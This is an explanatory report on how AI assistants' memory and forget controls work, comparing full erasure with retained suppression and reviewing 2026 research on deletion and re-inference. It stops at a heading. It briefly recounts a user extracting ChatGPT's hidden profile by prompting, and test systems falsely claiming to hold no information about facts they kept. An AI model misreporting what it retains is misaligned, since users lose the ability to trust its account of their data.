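# Choosing between full erasure and retained suppression in AI assistant memory settings

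## How assistants remember, and what their forget controls do now

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot is a chat program built on a large language model, which is software that takes in text and writes what should come next. The model alone carries nothing over between conversations. The companies add separate storage, which they call memory, to hold details about the user, and the system feeds some of these details back to the model when the user writes again. People who leave memory on do not have to explain every week that they are vegetarian or that they teach English, but a subject they mentioned once can come back months later in a conversation about something else.

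Sometimes users never want to encounter a subject again, such as an illness, a former partner or a death. They may want the assistant to keep no trace of it, or they may want the assistant to avoid it. These wishes conflict because the system can only avoid a subject if it keeps a note of what to avoid, and that note is a trace. With no trace, nothing in memory would lead the assistant to raise the subject, or to avoid it when it comes up from another source.

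### Where the information sits

A user's information usually sits in several places. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, though which of these it can use depends on plan and region.

A chat is the transcript of a conversation. A saved memory is an item about the user, such as "has a nut allergy", stored separately from the chat it came from. The user can ask the system to save one, and the system may also do so unasked. Custom instructions are general directions that the user writes for the assistant to follow. The system may also keep a memory summary, a profile of the user that it writes and updates from chats and other sources. With connected apps, the information stays in the mailbox or calendar, and the assistant looks it up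 there.

One remark can therefore exist in several versions. For example, a user mentions a holiday in a chat, and the system saves a memory about it and adds to its summary that the user likes the seaside. The later versions are derived copies, which are summaries, inferences or earlier replies that carry information from a source the user wants removed. Deleting the chat does not necessarily delete them.

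The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, published a lightly redacted copy of ChatGPT's profile of him, which he obtained by asking the model to print the text under certain headings. It recorded his home town, his fondness for pelicans, his work with databases and the months in which he had discussed each of them. It also included his average message length and a count of recent messages marked as "bad interaction quality". The system had compiled all of this from his ordinary use, not from memories he had asked it to save.

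### How stored information reaches a reply

A stored memory affects a reply only if the system inserts it into the context, which is the text given to the model when it writes a reply. Retrieval is the search that picks which stored memories to insert.

Some systems load a profile automatically, and others search when a search seems useful. In 2025 Willison, relying on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, described ChatGPT as inserting its summary into the context at the start of every new chat. In *Claude Memory*, Willison (2025) reported from Shlok Khemani's reverse engineering that Claude instead began each conversation blank and called a tool to search old transcripts, which the user could see it doing. Both products have changed since. OpenAI now states that ChatGPT searches the user's history for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the answer. Claude now saves memories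 as the user chats and makes them available in the next conversation, and searching old chats is a separate feature.

Google faces the selection problem on a larger scale, because Gemini can access a user's mail and photos. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's paper on this feature, Venkatachary (2026) explains that Gemini 3 can take in one million tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). A user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude, so the system has to select from them. In Google's method, called "context packing", the model searches the personal data, and the system selects and condenses the results. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini looks for the trip in recent emails and for past restaurant reservations to work out what the user likes.

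That search through old reservations matters for unwanted subjects because the system treated the past as relevant when the user hadn't asked about it. Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asked for a pelican costume, and the resulting picture had a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay" behind the dog. When he asked why, ChatGPT answered, in part, that he had mentioned being there before. A model's account of its own output is weak evidence, but the town did appear in the profile he extracted. The sign was harmless and he had it removed with one message, but a more painful detail could appear in the same way.

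All of this is separate from what the model learned in training, when a company adjusts the model's internal numbers using a very large body of text. The result of training is the same for everyone who uses that model. Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president for the Gemini app, gives an example of the difference in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. He was in line at a tyre shop and needed his minivan's licence plate number. Gemini read it from a picture in his photo library, placed it in the context and used it once. Google had not trained the model on the number.

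This separation is incomplete, though. Google trains on prompts and replies after taking steps to filter or obfuscate personal data. According to Venkatachary, it also trains on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped to answer a prompt. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when "Improve the model for everyone" is on, a setting in ChatGPT's data controls rather than its memory settings. If the unwelcome subject is public, such as a well-known disaster, the model will also have learned about it in training, and clearing the user's saved memory will not remove that knowledge.

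### Tom

Suppose a woman has used the same assistant for two years. After her brother, Tom, dies, she types, "Never bring up Tom again."

At that moment, information about him is stored in six places. A saved memory reads "Brother Tom lives in Leeds, keen cyclist". She looked for a present for his fortieth birthday in one old chat, planned a cycling holiday with him in another, and asked what his diagnosis meant in a third. The memory summary has a line about how close she is to her brother. The calendar she has connected to the assistant has a recurring entry for his birthday in June.

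None of the six records that Tom is dead. A helpful assistant working only from the stored material would assume he was alive and suggest a present for his upcoming birthday. Google admits that Gemini can make this kind of mistake. Venkatachary lists "missing major life changes", such as a divorce or a death in the family, among its known faults, and gives the example of Gemini suggesting an anniversary dinner with a partner the user is no longer with.

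Her request sets a boundary, a user's standing instruction that the assistant not raise a given topic. Resurfacing is the return of an unwanted topic after the user has set a boundary, as would happen if the assistant mentioned Tom in a later reply.

Full erasure removes the information and everything derived from it from all the assistant's stores, and leaves no record of the boundary. For Tom's sister, this means deleting all six traces. The message in which she made the request is a seventh, which is easy to overlook but also has to be deleted because it contains his name.

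Retained suppression keeps a record of the boundary so that the assistant can avoid the topic, whether or not the system also keeps the original information. The suppression record is whatever the system stores to enforce the boundary, such as a plain instruction ("do not mention the user's brother Tom"), a flag on the saved memory, a category like "bereavement", or a coded value.

Suppose an aunt then emails about a memorial ride on Tom's birthday, and the assistant has access to the mailbox. After full erasure, the assistant would treat this like any other email and may well suggest adding the ride to the calendar. Under retained suppression, the system has reason to leave the email alone because it still stores Tom's name, or something that stands for it.

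Few of today's controls fit either definition. Most delete information from one store and leave the others unchanged, so "erases" in the product descriptions below has that narrower sense. A control suppresses if it keeps the information but holds back its use on a particular topic. Many controls do neither; they switch off memory as a whole or stop it from growing, and do nothing specific to Tom.

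### ChatGPT

ChatGPT has a button that comes close to what Tom's sister asked for. In the memory summary, where the option is available, a user can select "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says the button reduces future references to the information and does not delete the original source. A user can get a similar result by telling ChatGPT in a chat not to use the information, which also leaves the underlying chat, file or email in place. This is a soft form of suppression, because "reduces" leaves room for an occasional mention, which a boundary as defined above does not allow.

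To press the button on a line about Tom, his sister has to open the summary and find the line. That is re-exposure, meaning that the system shows users the topic they asked to avoid. OpenAI states that the summary can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that it does not display individually. ChatGPT may therefore have information about Tom even if the summary doesn't mention him. Sources, a panel that may appear under a reply and name the chats, memories, files or emails behind it, also may not show every factor that shaped the response.

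Tom's sister would have to remove him from each store separately. She would have to delete the saved memory itself, because deleting the chat that produced it does not necessarily delete the memory. She would also have to delete the three chats, because deleting the memory leaves every mention of him in past conversations. She would then have to remove him from the summary, any files in her Library, and the calendar, where she can delete the entry or disconnect the app. Disconnecting the app stops future access but leaves the conversations that have already used its content.

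A shorter help page, OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, lists only two steps, deleting the saved memory and deleting the chat where the user first shared the information. Someone in her position who followed only those steps would still have two chats, the birthday, and possibly a line in the summary. Archiving the chats would not be enough either, because OpenAI now lists archived chats among the places to clear, although Willison concluded in 2025 that archiving a conversation kept it from influencing later ones.

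Deletion also takes time. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days, which it says is for safety and debugging. When a user turns off the "Reference chat history" setting, OpenAI schedules what it remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves stay.

"Delete and turn off memory", the most drastic option in the summary's menu, deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and turns the feature off, but it also leaves past chats in place. If the user later turns Memory back on, ChatGPT may create new remembered information from any chats that remain. Tom's sister could delete the memory in March, turn the feature back on in May, and find that it has remembered information about her brother again by June.

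OpenAI does not specify how much "Don't mention this again" reduces mentions, or whether the choice also covers connected apps and the web searches that ChatGPT can tailor with remembered details. It does not mention a list where users could review or undo such choices. Some plans have a version history for saved memories, but OpenAI does not explain whether a deleted memory stays visible there. It does say that turning memory off does not disable limited uses of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

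### Claude

Anthropic organises Claude's memory as a list of topics. In *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers appears under "Topics" on a settings page, where users can open, edit or delete each topic. This is a stronger claim of completeness than OpenAI makes for its summary. Users can also tell Claude in a chat what to forget, and the change applies from the next conversation.

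Deleting a topic erases it from that one store. Users can also edit a topic to remove only part of it, by describing the change in a prompt bar, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. If Tom's sister has a broader topic about her family that mentions him, she can have him removed and keep the rest.

Under Anthropic's current system, Claude's memory entries remain after the conversation they came from expires or the user deletes it. This reverses the older system, which some Enterprise customers still have, where Claude's summary dropped deleted conversations within 24 hours. Users who learned under the older system that deleting a chat clears the memory would be mistaken about the current one.

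Conversely, deleting Tom's topic leaves the three chats in place, and on paid plans Claude can search past chats. Anthropic presents this search as something the user prompts, so it is less likely to bring up Tom without being asked. But a request such as "find the holiday ideas we discussed" could bring back the cycling trip. Users can turn the search off separately, and when Claude refers to an old conversation, it adds a citation with an option to delete that conversation.

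Claude lets users pause or reset its memory as a whole. Pausing keeps the existing memory but stops Claude from using it or adding to it, so any memories of Tom are available again when the user unpauses. This is neither erasure nor suppression in the sense relevant here. Resetting erases far more than the memories of Tom. It permanently deletes all memories, including the separate ones Claude keeps for each project (a workspace for related chats).

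Claude also has what can be called a category rule, which is a standing rule for a class of information rather than a particular fact. By default, Claude does not store information about topics such as the user's health, race, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. A user can opt in, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves such information. If the user declines the notice or later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has already saved.

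It is unclear how much information about Tom this rule would cover. Anthropic does not name bereavement among the sensitive subjects, though its list ends with "other similar areas", and it says Claude remembers "the people and places in your work and life" by default. Tom's diagnosis might fall under health, but Anthropic mentions only the user's own health. The rule governs only what Claude stores and does not limit what Claude may bring up from the current chat or from a search.

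Anthropic does not explain whether "forget Tom" leaves anything behind, or whether Claude would start a new topic on Tom the next time his sister mentioned him. For both deleted and existing memories, it points to its general retention policies for chats. It does rule out one possible record, the audit log for organisations, which does not include individual members' memory edits.

### Gemini

To delete something that Gemini remembers from a connected app, the user must delete all chats containing the information and disconnect the app that holds it. Google explains that Gemini might still use the information from a past chat if the user only disconnects the app, or find it in the app if the user only deletes the chats.

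To follow the second half of that advice, Tom's sister would have to cut Gemini off from all her mail and appointments just to hide one birthday, because Gemini connects to Google Workspace as a unit that includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive. She could delete the calendar entry instead, but she may want to keep it, and Google warns that such a change may not affect Gemini until days later. Deleting the chats removes more than it does in some other products. According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, it also deletes the related activity record and any documents or apps the user created in the chat.

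Google has added a memory summary to Gemini. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes it as a list of bullet points that subscribers in the United States can rewrite or delete line by line. Deleting a line erases it from the summary, but TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* points out that the conversation behind it stays. Turning Memory off stops Gemini from saving new facts but leaves the old ones in place. Neither article establishes whether Gemini could add a deleted line again from the remaining conversation.

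Engadget reports that Gemini keeps a memory history, which records the changes a user makes to the summary and when they made them. So if Tom's sister deletes the line about her brother, the history will show that she changed something on that date. Engadget does not report whether the deleted wording can still be read there.

Google's suppression rule covers categories of sensitive data, such as health. Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about such data, in Woodward's words, but will discuss it if the user asks. This resembles a boundary because it separates raising a subject from answering questions about it. However, Google sets the categories and promises only to aim for this. Users can also turn personalisation off for a single chat, which keeps Tom out of that chat unless they mention him, but Google can still save the chat and use it to personalise another one.

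### Copilot

Microsoft runs one Copilot for consumers and another, Microsoft 365 Copilot, for people who use its office software. Users of the consumer version can ask Copilot to remove an item from its memory, for example by saying "Forget that I like science fiction movies". "Delete all Memory" clears everything Copilot remembers but leaves the conversation history. Turning off personalisation has a similar result. Microsoft says Copilot then forgets its memories of past conversations, though the user can still read those conversations. Users can also keep particular conversations out of personalisation by deleting them.

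Microsoft also suggests that users check a memory change by asking Copilot again, "What do you know about me?" This works well enough for a film genre, but it risks re-exposure for Tom's sister, who would learn that the deletion had failed by reading his name.

Microsoft says that saved memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot stay until the user deletes them, even if the user deletes the chat they came from. It also says that Copilot merges related memories and updates outdated ones. Merging could fold "brother Tom, keen cyclist" into a general item about cycling weekends, where his sister would not think to look for him.

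### The controls side by side

| Assistant | Control | Kind | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "Don't mention this again" | Suppresses (reduces references) | The chat, file or email behind the information |
| ChatGPT | Delete a saved memory | Erases one store | Mentions in past chats; possibly logs for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT | Delete a chat | Erases one store | Separate saved memories from that chat |
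| ChatGPT | "Delete and turn off memory" | Erases what the summary shows | Past chats |
| ChatGPT | Turn off "Reference chat history" | Erases what the system drew from chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Claude | Delete a topic | Erases one store | Past chats |
| Claude | Delete a chat | Erases one store | Memory entries from that chat |
| Claude | Pause memory | Neither | The whole memory, unused |
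| Claude | Reset memory | Erases all memories | Past chats |
| Claude | Turn off sensitive topics | Erases saved items in those categories and blocks new ones | Everything outside the categories |
| Gemini | Delete a line of the summary | Erases one store | The original chat; a dated history of the change |
| Gemini | Delete a chat | Erases one store | The same information in connected apps |
| Gemini | Disconnect an app | Neither (cuts access) | The app's data, and chats that mention it |
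| Gemini | Turn Memory off | Neither | What Gemini has already learned |
| Copilot (consumer) | Ask it to forget an item | Erases one store | Other items in memory |
| Copilot (consumer) | "Delete all Memory" | Erases all memories | Conversation history |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Delete a chat | Erases one store | Saved memories from that chat |

No single control in the table amounts to full erasure. Only ChatGPT's button works on a topic of the user's choosing without deleting anything.

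### Whether a request to forget leaves a record

In the instructions described above, none of the four companies states whether a request to forget leaves a record that the assistant will act on later. They do document other traces, such as OpenAI's 30-day logs, Gemini's history of edits, and the chat in which the user made the request, unless the user deletes that too. None of these is a suppression record, and a debugging log, for example, does not stop the assistant from suggesting a birthday present. For a while after deleting a memory, a user can therefore have the disadvantage of a remaining trace without the protection of a suppression record.

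The gap in the documentation is more awkward for "Don't mention this again". OpenAI leaves the source in place and promises fewer references to it, but does not indicate which of at least two possible designs it uses. The system could drop the line from the summary and store nothing else, but the next update, drawing on the same three chats, could then write the line again. Or the system could store a note that the user does not want to hear about Tom, and check it whenever it updates the summary or writes a reply. This would work more reliably, but the note would be a suppression record, and users might reasonably ask where it is stored, who can read it and what deletes it.

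Users who want a visible record of what an assistant should not mention have to write it themselves. ChatGPT has custom instructions, Claude accepts requests to remember something, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of what people can save. A user could enter "Never mention my brother Tom" in any of these places. This is a manual form of retained suppression, and it stops working when the feature that applies it is off. Microsoft notes that an administrator can stop Microsoft 365 Copilot from applying custom instructions without removing them. The instruction about Tom would then remain stored but have no effect.

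Assistants also don't always follow a stored preference while the feature is on. Venkatachary lists overlooked corrections among Gemini's known faults. For example, a user mentions not usually eating steak, and a week later Gemini recommends a steakhouse. According to the paper, this often happens with more ambiguous prompts, so Tom's sister has reason to word her instruction as plainly as she can and include his name.

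## Full erasure, and how an erased topic comes back

To offer full erasure, a company would first have to find every derived copy of the information, including replies that draw on it without repeating the original words. Several research groups worked on this problem in 2026. Most studied how completely a system can delete information, but their results also help explain why a topic can return even after every copy has been deleted.

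### What an erasure has to reach

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, defines deletion for a chat history. Any message in a reply's context may have influenced that reply, so a system that deletes the message has to delete the reply too. The same goes for every later reply whose context contained that reply. Ohrimenko calls the whole collection the dependence set of a message m, or Dep(m):

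Dep(m) = {m}, together with Dep(m′) for every reply m′ whose context contained m

The system computes Dep(m) by starting from the message and finding the replies that had it in their context, then the replies that had those in their context, and so on until it finds no more. A correct deletion removes everything in Dep(m) and keeps everything else, so wiping the whole history would not qualify.

Her example is an eight-message chat in which the user writes the odd-numbered messages and the assistant writes the even-numbered replies. Message 1 is "I live in Paris", and message 2 acknowledges it. The system has message 1 in context when it writes replies 2, 4 and 8, but not when it writes reply 6. It records this in a provenance graph, which has an arrow from each message to every reply that had it in context. Arrows run from message 1 to replies 2, 4 and 8, and no arrows lead out of those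 three. To erase message 1, the system has to remove those replies as well, but it can keep the rest of the chat. A search for "Paris" would have found only messages 1 and 2, although anyone reading replies 4 and 8 could work out where the user lives.

The size of the set depends on what the system puts in the context. If it had included the whole chat each time, reply 6 would also have to be erased. A very short context doesn't solve the problem either. In a second version of the example, the model receives only the latest five messages, so message 1 is no longer in the context when the model writes reply 8. That reply still reveals the location, because reply 4 took the location from message 1 and is still in the context.

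Ohrimenko reproduced the effect in Gemini in August 2026. The user said they lived in Paris and asked about the river, swimming and museums, then deleted the part of the chat that named the city. The remaining replies still mentioned the Seine and the Louvre. When the user asked for a paragraph for a job application, including a preferred city, Gemini named Paris. She also showed a fact returning in ChatGPT after the user had asked it to forget, and in Copilot after the user had removed the saved memory and Copilot had said it would not retain the information. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often erased facts return. The Gemini case is close to what Tom's sister would want to avoid, because the detail appeared in a text about something else.

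Information from a chat can also be stored outside it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of a woman who tells her assistant a new door code. By the time she asks it to forget the message, the code may also be in a daily summary, an extracted fact, a profile entry, the search index, last night's backup, and database space that the system has marked as free but not yet overwritten. They found that mem0, an open-source memory program that developers add to assistants, copies the old text of a memory into a history table when it deletes the memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds audit records and stores that several assistants share to the list of places.

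Ameur and her co-authors avoid the need to find all these copies by encrypting them. Their system computes the key for each memory from the keys of everything in the model's input when it wrote that memory. Destroying the original message's key then makes every later memory that depended on it unreadable, including the copies in old backups. In their test, an attacker who held all the files and the current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. The attacker recovered 67 when each item had its own independent key, and none when the keys were linked.

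In many systems, "forgetting" means something weaker than erasure. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with persistent memory, the most common method is decay, in which old records gradually lose weight in retrieval. The right question can still bring back a decayed record. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes forgetting from deletion for the same reason.

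Another weaker rule keeps anything that other conversations support. *Stashbird* (2026) describes a memory that stores people, things and the relations between them, and lists the conversations that support each one. When the user deletes a conversation, the system removes only the relations that no other conversation supports. This makes sense for a user who is tidying up. But if Tom's sister deleted the chat about his birthday present, the system would still remember that she has a brother called Tom, because the chat about the cycling holiday supports it. Even an entry with no remaining support can stay, with its details cleared, if it links to other entries that survive.

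### The cost of a strict rule

A strict rule deletes everything that depends on the erased message. If each reply is written with the previous exchange in its context, deleting one message means deleting everything after it. A summary of two years of chats depends on all of them, so deleting any one chat also means deleting the summary and every reply that used it.

Ameur and her co-authors calculate the chance that a memory survives when a user forgets a random share p of all messages. The memory survives only if the user forgets none of the f messages the model saw when writing it, which has a probability of about (1 − p)^f. If the user forgets 1% of messages, a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one written from a hundred has a 37% chance. In their experiments with the largest model, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when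 the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time.

Those percentages are calculated as if the forgotten messages were scattered at random. Most of Tom's sister's forgotten messages are in three chats, so she would probably lose less. The system would still have to delete her memory summary, because it draws on all her chats, including those three. It could then write a new summary from what was left. Ameur and her co-authors tested this kind of rewriting and found that it restored the quality of the answers but required running the model again for each affected session.

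Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, does not record deletion requests by default. She notes that a system that does record them has to keep them out of later contexts, or it defeats the purpose of the deletion. However, her definition allows a system to mark messages as unavailable to the model without physically deleting them. The text about Tom would then still be in storage, so this falls short of full erasure.

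### How well deletion by dependence works

DeLLM sits between the user and the model. For each new question, it looks up at most five earlier messages that resemble the question, gives them to the model as context, and adds the corresponding arrows to the provenance graph. Because each context is small, the dependence sets stay small.

Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with the same models using an ordinary memory, which keeps the conversation in the context, and using no memory. One set of tests used 100 invented people, each with ten personal facts. The simulated user told the system the facts, asked it to remove one, and then asked about it. The other set came from TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, and the user shared 440 facts and asked the system to remove 40. The table shows the percentage of questions about the removed facts that the model answered correctly,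 as judged by another language model.

| Model | Memory | TOFU, before request | TOFU, after | Personal facts, before request | Personal facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | None | 32.5 | 32.5 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | Ordinary | 75 | 70 | 100 | 96 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | DeLLM | 95 | 27.5 | 100 | 2.5 |
| gpt-5-nano | None | 35 | 35 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| gpt-5-nano | Ordinary | 89 | 95 | 100 | 98.5 |
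| gpt-5-nano | DeLLM | 92.5 | 37.5 | 100 | 2.5 |

With ordinary memory, asking the model to forget achieved almost nothing. On TOFU, gpt-5-nano's score rose from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests themselves may be responsible, because each one restated the fact closer to the question that followed. A request like "Never bring up Tom again" could have the same effect, since it puts his name in the most recent part of the conversation.

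DeLLM reduced accuracy on the deleted personal facts from 100% to 2.5% with both models. Accuracy on the other personal facts was 100% after the deletions. Its TOFU scores were 27.5% and 37.5%, about the same as those of a model with no memory. Ohrimenko checked by hand and found no trace of the answers in storage, so the model was guessing. DeLLM did reduce ordinary usefulness somewhat. On a separate set of long conversations with no deletion requests, it answered 79% and 69% of questions correctly with the two models, against 84% and 76% when the same models were given the whole conversation.

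In these tests, the user named the exact statement to remove, which made one part of the job easy. A request to remove everything about Tom is vaguer. The provenance graph doesn't help much here, because it tracks how information passes from messages into replies and has no arrows between two things the user typed independently. Ohrimenko's example is a user who writes "I live in Paris" and, separately, "I usually run next to river Seine". For Tom's sister, the birthday, the holiday and the diagnosis would be three separate starting points, and the system would have to find each one before it could follow any arrows.

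The obvious way to find them is to search for messages with a similar meaning. Ohrimenko tested deletion using this search alone on 20 of the invented people. The system gave every message a similarity score and deleted those above a threshold. At a strict threshold of 0.8, it deleted so little that the model could still answer about 80% of the questions about the facts meant to be deleted. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 reduced this to 9%, but accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM required a threshold of 0.1, which reduced accuracy on those other facts to 25.8%. The right threshold also varied between datasets.

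Ohrimenko proposes that the system show users everything it plans to delete and ask them to confirm. That would catch cases where it deletes too much or too little. It would also re-expose Tom's sister to the topic, because she would have to read every message about her brother to approve the list.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a leftover summary in *AfterDeleteBench*. They told an assistant a made-up code, let the system build a summary, and deleted the original message. A matched assistant went through the same steps without receiving the code. When asked directly for the code, the first assistant produced it in about two thirds of cases and the matched one never did, so the surviving summary must have been the source. They recovered nothing once the system removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message.

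Saleh and colleagues' summaries copied the stored text word for word, and their system had a complete record of which messages went into each summary. A commercial assistant's summaries are looser, and nobody outside the company can tell how complete its records are. But rewording information doesn't necessarily prevent a model from recovering it. In another experiment, only the code's three labelled parts and a rule for joining them remained, and the models still reassembled it in 62% to 99% of cases. Saleh and colleagues also measured separately whether a recovered code went back into memory and whether it came up in a new session. This distinction matters because an assistant that mentions Tom once after a deletion may save a new memory of him from its own reply.

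### When other records give the fact away

Deleting the whole dependence set still leaves records that never depended on the deleted message, and these may imply the same fact. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 456 secrets spread over fifteen invented conversations, each covering one to three months of someone's work, family and social life.

In one case, the user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by its chief financial officer's wife. No other message in the history states this secret, but together they reveal it by establishing that the company hired the firm, who owns the firm, whom the owner is married to, and what job the husband has. Two messages support each of these four facts, so the system has to delete both messages for at least one fact to prevent the inference.

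For each secret, Zhang and colleagues list the messages that disclose it and every minimal combination of other messages that implies it. To erase the secret, a user has to delete all the disclosures and at least one message from every combination. The average secret has about sixteen combinations, but they overlap, so the smallest sufficient deletion averages three messages and never exceeds five. In principle, a user can therefore erase a secret without losing much else.

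Zhang and colleagues test whether an assistant has forgotten a secret in two ways. Native recovery is how often the assistant correctly answers questions about the secret when it searches its memory in its usual way. Because a failure to answer may only mean that the search missed the evidence, they also measure residual recovery. For this, they skip the search, give the same model everything that survives from the disclosures and the evidence, and ask again. If the model can now answer, the system had not forgotten the secret, and a differently worded question might have revealed it.

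The difference can be large. In the simplest of the five memory designs, which stores each message unchanged, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could answer 95% of the questions before any deletion. After the system deleted the disclosures and anything derived from them, native recovery fell to 59.9%, while residual recovery stayed at 98.2%. The model then chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, from twenty candidates. Once the system had deleted these, native recovery fell to 10.3% and residual recovery to 44.3%. Someone testing this assistant by asking it questions would conclude that it had forgotten about nine secrets in ten, although more than four in ten could still be recovered from its memory.

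Across all five designs and four models, deleting the disclosures left residual recovery at 85% to 99%, and ten further deletions left it at 39% to 76%. Ten deletions could have broken every chain, so the system was choosing the wrong messages. The main reason was that the right ones often weren't among the twenty candidates, because the search returned messages that resembled the user's request and the evidence often didn't resemble it. In the case of the financial officer's wife, the evidence ranked between 3rd and 141st. The twenty candidates included only two pieces of it, from different links, and deleting both broke neither link. With fifty candidates, the model found and deleted both messages behind the marriage, which broke the chain.

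Zhang and colleagues designed these trails of evidence themselves, and how often ordinary chats contain them is unknown. Residual recovery is also a demanding test, since it gives the model the relevant records and a multiple-choice question. It suits a user who worries about someone deliberately looking for a secret. Tom's sister worries instead that the assistant will mention him unprompted when she asks about plans for June. Native recovery is closer to her experience, but it still depends on someone asking about the secret. An assistant that can answer a question about Tom may go years without bringing him up, and neither test measures how likely it is to mention him unprompted.

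### Asking an assistant to forget

Tom's sister made her request in a chat rather than with a delete button, so the assistant had to interpret it and act on it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with a benchmark called BEMULA, which has 50 invented dialogues containing 135 requests to forget. Some requests concern a single fact or a combination of facts, and others a whole category, a period of time, or something the assistant could infer. The rest replace an old fact with a new one.

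Each dialogue has a control version that is identical except that neutral small talk replaces the requests and the assistant's confirmations. Without the control, a system that never stored a fact would appear to have forgotten it perfectly. On most requests, a system gets credit for forgetting only if it can answer the question in the control version but not in the other. A similar comparison might help users check a boundary.

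To pass a request end to end, a system has to stop giving out the forgotten information, still answer questions about unrelated facts, learn a similar fact afterwards, and resist indirect or manipulative attempts to extract the forgotten information. Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems, and a setup that gives the model the entire conversation, with up to three models. No combination passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

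That figure somewhat understates how well the systems would work for an ordinary user, because one wrong answer fails the whole request. On direct questions alone, their success at forgetting ranged from 7% to 54%, which is still poor. One reason is that several systems could not delete anything in response to a chat message. They stored the request as another message, so asking them to forget a topic added to what they held about it.

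Other systems deleted or withheld facts that the user hadn't asked them to forget. LangMem, which can delete during a conversation, removed such facts, including the user's street address, when it ran on one of the models. The setup with the entire conversation couldn't delete anything, but with another model it often claimed to have no information about such facts. These refusals can be mistaken for forgetting if the test doesn't include unrelated questions.

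Requests about categories and periods were the hardest, because the system had to find and remove many entries while keeping neighbouring ones. A request to forget a brother is probably closer to these than to a request to forget one fact. The results don't carry over directly to the commercial settings, because Xie and colleagues tested memory systems for developers on invented dialogues and deliberately left out manual delete controls.

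### Four routes of return

Suppose a future assistant overcomes all of these problems and erases Tom perfectly. It removes the six stored traces, her request and any further derived copies. It also finds the other records that together would reveal him, and deletes enough of them to prevent this. Tom can still come up again. A topic can return through surviving copies, inference from other records, fresh entry from the user or a connected app, or a chance mention by a model that has no information about the boundary. Perfect erasure prevents only the first two.

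The simplest way for an erased topic to come back is through a surviving copy. The summary still contains a line about how close the user is to her brother, and the assistant uses it. By definition, a perfect erasure leaves no such line.

A model can also infer an erased topic when no copy of it remains. Suppose she had also asked how to register a death in Leeds, how to sell a road bike that belonged to someone else, and how long to wait before going back to work after a funeral. None of these messages names Tom, but a model that sees them together could infer that she has lost a cyclist who lived in Leeds, and could offer condolences in a reply about something else. A perfect erasure would have to prevent this inference too, which might mean deleting a message she wanted to keep, such as the one about registering the death.

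In fresh entry, the information arrives after the erasure is complete. In May she asks for help with a letter to a landlord because her brother's flat has to be empty by Friday. The assistant saves a memory about the flat, as it would for any user, and in July it asks her how the move went. Her aunt's email about the memorial ride is another example. The deletion didn't fail in either case, because the information wasn't there when it took place. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats searches and other tool use as a separate channel, because an assistant can use them to look up what its developers have removed from both the model and the memory. The paper argues that the assistant should also unlearn the habit of seeking out the information, but that would not help with an email that arrives without a search.

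BEMULA sometimes counts storing new information on an erased topic as a success. After most requests to forget, the simulated user states a new fact of the same kind, which the system has to learn. In one dialogue, the user asks the assistant to forget a plan to study critical care nursing, later mentions a possible master's degree in nurse anaesthesia, and then asks which programme it was. If the user only wanted to clear out an old plan, a good memory system should know the answer. But a user who wanted the whole subject of further study left alone would see it as a breach if the assistant stored the new plan and later brought it up.

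BEMULA's overall score multiplies the measures of forgetting by the measures of continued usefulness, one of which is learning similar facts. A system that never learned anything new on a forgotten subject would therefore score zero overall, even if it deleted everything correctly. That would be fair for a test of erasure, but a high score would not assure Tom's sister that the assistant would avoid the subject of her brother the next time his name came up.

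An assistant can mention an erased topic by chance, without any stored information. A user asks for a name for a character in a story, and the assistant suggests Tom. She asks for a sample birthday card and gets one for a brother who is turning forty. The TOFU results give some idea of how often a model can be right by luck. Models with no memory still answered about a third of the questions correctly, but they got less than 2% right on the personal facts. A model evidently lands on a topic more easily when the topic is predictable, and Tom is a common name. These were answers to direct questions, so they don't show how often a model would mention Tom unprompted.

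The sister may be unable to tell a coincidence from a failed deletion. In both cases, she asked the assistant never to mention Tom, and it has just mentioned him. After a perfect erasure, the system has no record to check the draft birthday card against before she sees it.

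## Retained suppression, and the trace it keeps

The system needs a suppression record to catch a birthday card addressed to Tom before his sister sees it. The record's form determines how much it reveals about Tom and how many mentions of him it can prevent.

### Forms of suppression record

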